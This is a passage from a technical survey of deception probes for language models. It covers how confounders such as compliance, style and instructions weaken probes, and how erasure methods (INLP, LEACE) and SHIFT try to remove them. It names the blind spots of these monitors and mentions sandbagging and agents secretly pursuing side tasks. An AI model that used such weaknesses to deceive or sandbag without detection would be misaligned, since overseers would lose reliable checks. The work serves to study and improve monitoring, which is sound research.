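Some personas score well below these averages. On Gemma 3 with the shared prompt, the AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard is only 0.693. The lowest-scoring persona is fictional on every model and in both conditions. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the models' training text describes these fictional worlds so extensively that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

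The near-perfect confounder scores are weak evidence of general reliability, because the researchers designed the training data around the confounders they test for. They say these scores should not come as a big surprise. The persona results are more informative, since the training data contain no personas and no free-form answers. But the shared prompt still sets truth against compliance and likelihood, the two confounders that the forced-opposite questions target. All of these tests concern false statements about simple facts or arithmetic, so they do not show whether the probe would detect an omission or a misleading half-truth.

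### How much the added examples contributed

The new probe differs from the Marks/Bürger truth probe in several ways, so von Klinski and colleagues added the changes one at a time on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Version | Persona data, own prompts | Persona data, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, read at the last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
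| Same, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Statements as replies in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Element symbols added | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The largest gain on the persona data comes from reading a different token, which doesn't break any correlation. With the shared prompt, this change raises the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.898. The forced-opposite questions raise it from 0.885 to 0.975. They have a much larger effect on the compliance test, where the score rises from 0.105 to 1.000.

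They may matter more on other models. On Gemma 4, the version with statements as chat replies scores 0.215 with the shared prompt, while the full probe scores 0.988. The full probe also includes the element symbols, but these made almost no difference on Llama.

### The labels of the added examples

Researchers who add examples in which truth and obedience conflict must decide how to label them. Von Klinski and colleagues label a true but disobedient answer honest. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) do the opposite for one of their datasets. Its prompt reads "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and a true or false statement follows. They count a true statement as a lie because it violates the user's expectation of a falsehood.

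Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on Llama 3.3 70B with several kinds of data. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs of about 0.55 on this inverted dataset. A probe trained only on the inverted dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as one would expect if it had partly learned to score truth as lying. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. They interpret this as evidence for a general direction that training on narrower data fails to find.

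The joint probe may rely on a different feature from the one von Klinski and colleagues wanted. With these labels, violating the user's expectation correlates with lying in the inverted dataset, and probably in the ordinary data too, so training on the combined data could strengthen the compliance confounder. A linear probe can apparently fit either labelling, so good performance on the combined data does not show which concept the probe has learned. Ying and colleagues also cross-validated within the same datasets, so their result does not show that the joint probe would work on a new kind of lie.

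### Varying the writing style

A developer who suspects that a probe relies on style can generate honest and deceptive replies in several styles. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tests this on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The basic training set has 1,000 factual questions, each answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to answer falsely. Probes trained on it have AUROCs of at least 0.998 on similar data.

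The same probes did much worse when the system prompt also asked for a style, such as pirate or Shakespearean speech. Across eight styles, the mean AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. The probes did worst on the largest model, possibly because it follows style instructions most faithfully.

The probes for the 4B and 27B models were then trained with added data in four styles (pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic) and tested on the remaining four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). Their mean AUROCs on these unseen styles were 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The paper concludes that the worse transfer at larger scale came from narrow training data, not from the models' representations.

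There is a problem with attributing the whole recovery to the added styles. The 27B experiment also switched from layer 27 to layer 34. These are the mean AUROCs of the 27B probes on the four unseen styles:

| 27B probe | Mean AUROC on unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, no added styles | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, no added styles | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, four styles added | 0.983 |

Adding styles at a fixed layer accounts for 0.062 of the improvement, and most of the rest seems to come from the change of layer. In the second experiment, the 27B probe without added styles also performs about as well as the 4B probe, which scores 0.916. This suggests that the decline with scale depended heavily on the choice of layer. The new layer was selected during the augmented training, so the varied data may have helped indirectly by leading to a better choice. The direct gain was still substantial where the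 original probe was weakest. On sarcastic replies, for instance, the AUROC at 27B rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

Varying the style also leaves the instruction as a confounder. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite being instructed to lie. The unaugmented 27B probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the successful lies and 0.998 on these correct answers, so it was evidently not detecting whether the answer was false. The paper suggests that the augmented probes may have learned features of the deceptive prompt that survive a change of style, although it does not rule out that they detect an intention to deceive. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations because both instructions appeared in every style and always matched the label.

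### Instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, kept the instruction-pair design but changed the instructions to be close to the deception that the monitor should detect. The instruction still correlates with the label.

They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, training facts, layers and sets of tokens. They used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in the probes' performance was associated with each factor. The instructions accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

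Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing, concealment and forgery. The concealment pair contrasts being transparent about the basis for a claim with hiding that basis. They also wrote seven control pairs for harmless behaviour such as joking, and 34 pairs that express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words. They tested on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

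| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen with its test labels | 0.797 |

The last row is an oracle, since it selects the best of the 16 probes using test-set results. This also exaggerates performance somewhat, because some probes will do well by luck. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% for a random choice. So a good part of the advantage appears to be real.

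The gains varied a lot between datasets. On a dataset in which the model plays a game of convincing someone of a false claim, the AUROC rose from 0.984 to 0.985. On questions from the MASK benchmark in which the model lies about well-known facts under pressure, it rose from 0.374 to 0.697. In one of these scenarios, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about outright lying did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would fit the compliance confounder.

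A developer would have to choose the instruction before seeing the labels. Natarajan and colleagues simulated this with 16 synthetic datasets, one for each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about 3 cases expected from random ranking, and it beat the original probe in 12. This moderately supports matching probes to known threats. However, they produced the synthetic replies by telling the model whether to deceive, so a probe that merely detects such instructions could also do well.

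Natarajan and colleagues conclude from the variance analysis that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the analysis would give much the same result if each probe detected something about its own instruction, because the test prompts resemble some instructions more than others. Probes trained on the test distributions reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so most of the remaining errors come from the training data and not from a lack of signal in the activations.

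### Training with a handful of deceptive examples

Instructing a model to deceive is a convenient way to get deceptive examples, but a developer might prefer confirmed cases of a model deceiving someone on its own. There may be very few of these and many honest replies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied whether probes can learn from such imbalanced data. They used honesty data from MASK on Llama 3.3 70B and, as a simpler task, spam emails on Gemma 2 9B.

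They compared balanced training sets with sets that kept the same few positive examples but included many more negative ones (340 honest replies for MASK and 1,750 ordinary emails for spam). The figures below are the average changes in AUROC from using the larger sets, across the five best kinds of probe.

| Positive examples | MASK honesty | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.045 |
| 50–150 | +0.007 | 0.000 |

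The extra negatives help when positives are very scarce and barely matter otherwise. It is unclear whether the benefit carries over to different data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 with 1–10 positives but lowered the share of spam detected at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031. They did not run a similar test for honesty.

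Neither experiment examined a confounder, but the two-coordinate example indicates which extra honest replies should help against one. Suppose that every deceptive training example has the confounder and that a share q of the honest ones has it too. The difference-of-means probe then scores

y + 4(1 − q)s

Deception outweighs the confounder once q exceeds three quarters, and at q = 1 the confounder drops out. The developer does not need any deceptive examples without the confounder. Ordinary chat would help little because it rarely has the confounder. For example, if all the known deception occurs under pressure to hide a mistake, the useful negatives are honest replies under the same pressure.

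Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o mini to write more spam based on 1 to 10 real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised the AUROC by an average of 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse on average. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to fit the style of the generated text. If so, that style was a new spurious feature, since only the positive class contained text from GPT-4o mini. Adding negative examples written by the same model might prevent this.

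### Large datasets and unknown confounders

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) applied several such controls at a much larger scale in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. They controlled for transcript length and number of messages. Where a group contained replies that a model had written itself, they added replies it had not written, so that a probe could not use this difference as a shortcut.

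About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing example. The model gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model says yes or no. The label depends on whether this last reply is false.

| First answer | "Yes, it was accurate" | "No, it was not" |
|---|---|---|
| True | honest | deceptive |
| False | deceptive | honest |

If the four cases are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label on its own. A linear probe cannot predict the label by adding up a feature for each, so it needs a feature in the activations that represents their combination.

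The best probes trained on this dataset reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting agents secretly pursuing a side task in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated work environments. This is strong transfer, since the training data was mostly simple conversations. How much the controls contributed is unclear, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also used far more data than earlier studies and more complex probes than logistic regression.

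Making the training data larger and more varied does not by itself remove confounders. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for malicious intent on a pool of 29 datasets, leaving out a dataset to test them on. The best kind of probe had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on datasets left out of training, compared with 0.998 on data like the training set, and on a few of the datasets every kind of probe failed badly. The paper's explanation is that intent is still correlated with surface properties of the individual datasets in the pooled data, so the probes learn a mixture of the two.

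Controlling for one confounder, as DolusChat does for the system prompt, can also leave a detector that misses nearly all lies of another kind. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector trained on this dataset with Llama 3.3 70B. But that figure combines lies produced with an added instruction, which the detector separated from truthful replies almost perfectly, and lies produced without one, of which it flagged only 2%.

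All these methods require someone to identify the confounder, or at least to include data in which it happens not to correlate with deception. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might fail because of confounders they did not identify.

Even when the confounder is known, it can be difficult to produce examples that separate it from deception, because a strong correlation means the model rarely generates them itself. In the forced-opposite questions, the model gave the honest answer a probability of less than 1%, so the researchers had to insert it. They could do this because anyone can check whether oxygen has the symbol O, and the label does not depend on what the model intended.

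The same shortcut does not work for sandbagging, because a wrong answer is sandbagging only if the model could have answered correctly and chose not to. Inserting a wrong answer does not create that intention. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tried to collect examples by keeping questions that a model answered correctly when told to be honest and wrongly when told to underperform. It found one usable example for each of the two smaller models and none for the two larger ones, out of up to 2,000 questions per model.

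## Erasing a labelled confounder from activations

Linear concept erasure changes the activations instead of the training examples. It requires labels for the confounder, such as a record of whether each reply obeyed its instructions. A developer uses these labels to compute a transformation that stops any linear classifier from predicting the confounder, then trains the deception probe on the transformed training activations. New activations go through the same transformation before the probe scores them, so new replies don't need confounder labels.

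Most experiments with erasure come from research on fairness, where the task might be to predict someone's profession and the confounder is gender.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the confounder from the activations. Call its weight vector w.
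2. Subtract from each activation its component along w, so that x becomes x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w. The new activations lie in the nullspace of w, the set of vectors whose product with w is zero, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the new activations and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.

One round is rarely enough, because many directions usually carry some information about the confounder. In an experiment on word embeddings (vectors that represent single words), a linear classifier could at first tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%.

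A small neural network still recovered gender from the same vectors with 85.0% accuracy. This is not a problem for a linear deception probe, but a more complex probe could still use the confounder. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to remove the information that nonlinear classifiers can use. After erasure with its method, three kinds of nonlinear classifier recovered gender from biographies with at most 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. The same three kinds of classifier could still predict profession with 73–75% accuracy.

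INLP can also do a lot of damage, since every round deletes another direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the two group means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less.

### LEACE

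Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved a result in *LEACE* that explains why one projection can be enough. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at the confounder if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the confounder. The "if" direction holds because, for a convex loss such as logistic loss, the average loss over a group of examples with the same confounder value is at least the loss at the group's average score. For a linear classifier, that average score is the score of the group's mean activation. So if all groups have the same mean, the classifier can do no better than giving every example the same score.

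Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the confounder's label s:

Cov(x, s) = E[xs] − E[x] E[s] = 0

Many transformations achieve this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine one that moves the activations least in mean squared distance. It rescales the activations to have equal variance in all directions, projects out the directions that covary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. For a confounder with two values, the closed form reduces to

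r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where c = Cov(x, s), μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (with a pseudoinverse if Σ has no inverse). The product cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the best linear prediction of the confounder from x, up to a constant, and LEACE subtracts a matching amount of c. It deletes only one direction.

LEACE can delete far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues had to delete 17 dimensions with LEACE to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT. Even after 20 rounds of INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

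They also erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession. The table gives the typical gap across professions.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

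In the last row, which is the closest to training a deception probe on erased activations, most of the gap has come back. LEACE equalises the average activations of men and women over the whole dataset, but the averages can still differ among nurses or among professors, and a refitted classifier can use those differences.

### The effect on a correlated deception signal

In the two-coordinate example, the activation is (y, 2s), where y is deception, s is the confounder, and E[ys] = 0.9. The covariance with s is

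c = (E[ys], 2E[s²]) = (0.9, 2)

This direction points partly along deception, because deception predicts the confounder. The best linear prediction of s is s itself, so LEACE gives

r(x) = (y, 2s) − (0.9, 2)s = (y − 0.9s, 0)

An ordinary perpendicular projection gives the same score, 2y − 1.8s, up to a constant, because deleting c from a two-dimensional space leaves only one linear score.

The score now has the right sign in every case. Deceptive replies score 0.2 with the confounder and 3.8 without it, and honest replies score −3.8 with it and −0.2 without it. But 95% of the source data have the smaller margin of 0.2, so a little noise can flip the sign. The next table gives the accuracy of difference-of-means probes with a threshold of zero when independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to both coordinates.

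| Relation of s to y in the test data | No erasure | Confounder erased | Deception coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = y in 95% of examples (source data) | 95% | 59% | 98% |
| s independent of y | 50% | 79% | 98% |
| s = −y throughout | 1% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Erasure corrects the inversion in the last row, but it makes the probe nearly useless on data like the training set. A developer who tested the probe only on such data would probably discard it.

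For a correlation of ρ, the remaining score is 2(y − ρs), and the margin when s = y is proportional to 1 − ρ. At ρ = 1, every activation is a multiple of (1, 2), which is also the direction of c, so erasure deletes the deception signal along with the confounder. Instruction pairs have ρ = 1, so erasing the instruction from them would leave the probe nothing to learn from.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conflict is general. When deception and the confounder are correlated, replies with the confounder are more often deceptive, so a correct deception probe gives them a higher average score than replies without it. Linear erasure forces the two averages to be equal. Any linear probe that still detects deception afterwards must therefore score equally deceptive replies differently depending on whether they have the confounder, as with the scores of 0.2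 and 3.8.

They also derive the approximate cost. Let A be the AUROC among replies that all have the confounder, or all lack it, and let β be the difference in the rate of deception between replies with and without the confounder. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, and A is the same in both groups and unaffected by erasure, the AUROC for deceptive replies with the confounder against honest replies without it becomes

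Φ((1 − β) Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With A = 0.95 and β = 0.77, this is about 0.65. He and colleagues tested the formula on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models, and the predicted losses tracked the measured ones.

A variant from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires erasure to preserve the covariance between the activations and the task label. For a two-valued confounder, it deletes the same direction as LEACE, so a linear probe retrained without a weight penalty makes identical predictions after either method. A penalised probe could still benefit from the added condition.

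### Locating the confounder with a classifier

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace a further problem with INLP to its use of a trained classifier to find the confounder. They assume the easiest case, in which the confounder has its own coordinates and those alone predict it perfectly. Training favours the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest examples. If the confounder and the task label go together in all of these examples, tilting the boundary slightly towards the task's coordinates widens the margin. The classifier therefore uses the task's coordinates even though they don't improve its accuracy. Projecting out this tilted direction removes part of the task signal and mixes the rest with the confounder.

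Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the confounder, because they had been trained only on examples that shared one value of it. INLP should not change their predictions. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the confounder. At every level of correlation above zero between the confounder and the label, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy ended below 60%.

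Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task with sentence length as the confounder, the task and confounder labels agreed in 80% of examples. By the round when accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier fixed in these experiments, whereas a developer would train the deception probe after erasure. Training at that stage can correct for some of the mixing but cannot restore a signal that INLP has deleted.

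LEACE avoids part of this criticism. It computes the covariance directly, so examples near a boundary have no special influence, and it does not delete directions over repeated rounds. But the covariance contains a deception component whenever the deception and confounder labels are correlated. In the two-coordinate example, a fixed probe that uses only the first coordinate outputs y before LEACE and y − 0.9s afterwards. LEACE therefore makes a probe that did not use the confounder depend on it, which fails the sanity check that Kumar and colleagues propose for removal methods.

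INLP's first round does better on this example. Without noise, the widest-margin classifier for s uses only the second coordinate, and deleting that coordinate leaves y intact. But y still predicts s with 95% accuracy, so a second round deletes y too. The damage comes from requiring that no linear classifier predict the confounder, because deception itself predicts it.

Kumar and colleagues also propose a score for how much a classifier relies on a confounder. It compares the classifier's accuracy with that of a clean classifier on examples that break the usual correlation, and it is zero when the two accuracies are equal. This score can miss overcorrection. At the noise level used above, the erased probe is over 99.9% accurate on those examples and the clean probe is 97.7% accurate, so the score is only about 0.02. But the erased probe is only 57% accurate on examples that follow the correlation,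 which worst-group accuracy would reveal.

### Erasing the confounder within each class

It is better to make the confounder unpredictable from the activations within each class of reply, deceptive or honest. The confounder may still be predictable from whether a reply is deceptive, but that does no harm in a monitor. In the two-coordinate example, y is constant within each class, so the within-class covariance with s lies entirely along the second coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves exactly y.

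Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of this idea in 2020. In each round of INLP, they trained the confounder classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen class of the main task. In one experiment, they predicted the sentiment of tweets, with the writer's dialect as the confounder. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, INLP reduced the gap in true-positive rates between dialects from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy also fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Some loss is expected because the sentiment classifier can no longer exploit the correlation. However, accuracy after INLP was 0.75 when dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated, so INLP probably removed some information about sentiment as well.

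He and colleagues apply the same principle to LEACE. Their method computes the covariance with the confounder separately in each class and deletes both directions, which removes at most two dimensions when the labels are binary. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the confounder was a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The method recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier lost under LEACE, and it left about as much information about the tube within each class as LEACE did.

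This approach needs examples labelled for both deception and the confounder, and it cannot help when the two always coincide. In that case the confounder doesn't vary within a class, so the covariances are zero and the method changes nothing. A developer with these labels could instead reweight the training data until deception and the confounder are uncorrelated.

Erasure may have an advantage when deceptive examples are scarce, because honest replies alone are enough to estimate the confounder's direction. If the confounder is compliance, these replies could be true answers that obey a formatting rule and true answers that break it. Erasure would then depend on disobedience changing the activations in the same way when the model is lying.

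### Erasure in research on truth and deception

No published study appears to have erased a labelled confounder from activations and then trained a deception probe on them. Existing work on truth and deception mostly applies erasure to the property the probe is supposed to detect.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* includes an INLP probe, but trains it on deception labels and does not try to remove a confounder. On four kinds of lies told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the probe had a mean AUROC of 0.47, the same as plain logistic regression. We can learn little from this result about removing confounders. *Caught in the Act* (2025) also uses INLP, in a study of deceptive arguments written by Qwen models.

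Ying and colleagues used erasure to map how Llama 3.3 70B represents truth. They trained a probe on several kinds of truth at once, projected out its direction, and repeated the process to get a series of directions that worked across all the kinds. After removing four of these directions, they could still train probes that were accurate on one kind of truth but close to chance on the others. In a separate experiment, they used LEACE to erase truth from selected kinds of statement. Probes trained on another kind remained accurate on it but fell to chance on the erased kinds.

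If the model's representation of compliance is similarly fragmented, an eraser fitted on formatting rules might not remove the part that encodes obeying a persona prompt. The compliance test from von Klinski and colleagues would be a good way to check. On Llama, the Marks/Bürger lie probe fails that test but does well on the persona data with a shared prompt. Successful erasure would raise the probe's score on the compliance test without lowering its score on the persona data.

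Such an experiment would need a fairly large set of labelled replies, because LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues show that, for a strong confounder, the squared difference in means that remains on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. The activations of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, so an eraser fitted on a few hundred replies could leave much of the confounder in place.

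## SHIFT: ablating features that a person judges irrelevant

Better training data and linear erasure both require some examples in which deception occurs without the confounder, or the confounder without deception. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, for cases without such examples. A person inspects the SAE latents that a classifier relies on, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and ablates them.

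### When the confounder predicts every label

Sometimes a developer cannot collect data that separates the intended feature from a spurious one. For instance, all the deceptive transcripts may come from one experiment and all the honest ones from another. Marks and colleagues also worry about this problem when language models are trained on human feedback. If people only judge answers on tasks that are easy for them, the answers they approve of are also the good ones, so approval and quality predict the reward equally well.

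Samuel Marks, SHIFT's first author, later gave an example closer to deception. One mechanism in a model might output the answer that the model represents as correct, and another might output the answer that people think is correct. The two mechanisms give the same answer in every case that people can label correctly.

SHIFT uses information from outside the labelled data. In the two-coordinate example, a perfect correlation makes every source activation either (1, 2) or (−1, −2), so no calculation on those activations and labels can separate deception from the confounder. But an SAE learns its dictionary from much broader text, where the two may often occur separately, so it may have some latents along the first coordinate and others along the second. A person who recognises the second group as the confounder can ablate it, leaving (y, 0), which contains only deception. If the SAE has instead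 learned a single latent for the combination (1, 2), ablating that latent removes deception along with the confounder.

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and list the latents with large effects.
2. Inspect each latent on the list and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents.
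4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with the ablations in place.

None of these steps uses labels for the confounder. Marks and colleagues took the idea from other researchers, who had interpreted and ablated unwanted components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

### Estimating how much each latent matters

The first step measures a latent's indirect effect, meaning the change in some measure of the output when an experimenter changes the latent and lets the rest of the model run as usual. For classifiers, Marks and colleagues set the latent to zero. If a is the latent's coefficient on an input x, its indirect effect on a measure m is

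IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

where do(a = 0) means that the experimenter holds a at zero while the model processes x. The measure they suggest is the classifier's loss,

m = −log C(y | x)

where C(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label y. A positive effect means that the loss rises without the latent, so the latent was helping the classifier. There is also a version for pairs of inputs, in which the latent takes its value from a second input instead of zero. An experimenter could run the model on "The teacher", for example, with one latent set to its value on "The teachers".

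The candidates include latents in layers before the one the classifier reads, since these affect the classifier through later computation. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on the outputs of both sublayers and on the residual stream after each layer. They trained one more on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Each SAE has more than 30,000 latents, so measuring each latent's effect directly would require a huge number of runs.

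Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It multiplies the change in the latent by the gradient of the measure:

IE ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for all latents. For latent i in an SAE, ∂m/∂a = ∇ₓm · vᵢ by the chain rule, so the estimate is −fᵢ(x) (∇ₓm · vᵢ). At the layer that a linear probe reads, ∇ₓm is a multiple of the probe's weight vector w, so the estimate is proportional to fᵢ(x) (w·vᵢ), the latent's contribution to the probe's score. The gradient extends this measure of contribution to earlier layers.

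Attribution patching assumes that the loss changes linearly as the latent falls to zero, and it can be badly wrong when the classifier is very confident. Suppose that the score for the correct label is 1 + 5f, where f is the coefficient of a gender latent and equals 1 on this biography. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.8%. Setting f to zero would lower the probability to 73.1% and raise the loss from 0.002 to 0.313, so the true indirect effect is 0.311. Attribution patching estimates an effect of only 0.012, because the loss curve is almost flat at f = 1.

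Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the latent's actual value:

IE ≈ −a · (1/N) Σₖ ∂m/∂a evaluated at (k/N)a, for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Marks and colleagues use N = 10. In the example, this gives 0.381, which is somewhat too high but far closer to 0.311. They found that attribution patching was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model, so they used integrated gradients. Integrated gradients takes more compute because it needs several gradients per latent, and it cannot process two latents in parallel if one influences the other.

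They then sum each latent's effects over the tokens of each training example, average these sums across examples, and keep the latents whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

Neither approximation accounts for redundancy. Suppose the score is 11, and two gender latents each contribute 5 of it. Ablating one lowers the score to 6 and raises the loss by only about 0.002. Ablating both lowers the score to 1 and raises the loss by 0.313. Ranking latents by their individual effects could therefore leave both below the threshold, even though the classifier depends heavily on gender. Repeating the ranking after each round of ablation would catch some of these cases.

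### Which latents to ablate

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on their classifier of male professors and female nurses. The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset with labels for profession and gender. The classifier is a logistic regression on Pythia-70M's residual stream at the second-to-last layer, averaged over the biography's tokens.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 latents from the first step irrelevant to profession and kept the other 12. One latent that they ablated is active on female-associated words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely to come next. One that they kept is active on words related to nursing, such as "RN". Many of the 67 detect gendered pronouns or names.

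Raters found these latents unusually easy to understand. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, the 30 latents with the largest effects in this task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen latents and 36.0 for the individual neurons with the largest effects. The raters came from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect a random sample of people would disagree more. They also noticed that raters tended to describe a latent by its topic, such as politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns.

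The judging may have been easier than in a real application for two reasons. First, Marks and colleagues had built the training set themselves, so they already knew that gender was the confounder when they inspected the latents. Second, they judged each latent using passages from The Pile, a large collection of general text that presumably includes some male nurses and female professors. This gave the person judging indirect access to text, though unlabeled, in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated. The second reason may not matter much, since a latent active only on "she" and "her" would look like a gender latent even in the training biographies.

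Ablating a latent is narrower than linear erasure. LEACE deletes a direction from every activation, whereas SHIFT subtracts fᵢ(x)vᵢ, which is zero wherever the latent is inactive, and leaves other latents' contributions along vᵢ unchanged. This could preserve more of the deception signal if deception and a confounder have overlapping directions. More of the confounder could also remain, either in latents below the threshold or in the SAE's error term.

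### Results on Pythia-70M

The table gives results on the balanced test data. Gender accuracy is the share of biographies where the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
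| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, SHIFT matches the oracle's overall accuracy and comes within three percentage points of the oracle's accuracy on the worst group. Most of the improvement comes from the ablation itself. Ablating the same number of random latents had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on which latents are ablated.

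The first two columns also determine how well each classifier does on people who fit the training correlation and people who break it. A correct answer about a male professor or a female nurse always matches the person's gender, and a correct answer about a male nurse or a female professor never does. If P is profession accuracy and G is gender accuracy, then

accuracy on male professors and female nurses = P + G − 50%

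accuracy on male nurses and female professors = P − G + 50%

The original classifier correctly classifies 99.3% of the people who fit the correlation and 24.5% of those who break it. After SHIFT, these figures are 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining raises them to 95.1% and 91.1%. A developer who had only data like the training set would see accuracy fall from 99.3% to 92.5% after the ablation and could not measure the gain on people who break the correlation. They would have to rely on their own judgement of which latents are irrelevant.

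Retraining could have undone the debiasing. Gender still predicts the training labels, so a retrained classifier should pick up whatever gender information the ablation left. When Belrose and colleagues refitted a profession classifier after LEACE, most of the gap between men and women came back. In the SHIFT experiment, gender accuracy fell slightly further after retraining, from 54.0% to 52.0%. The ablation evidently removed enough gender information to make profession much easier to learn than gender.

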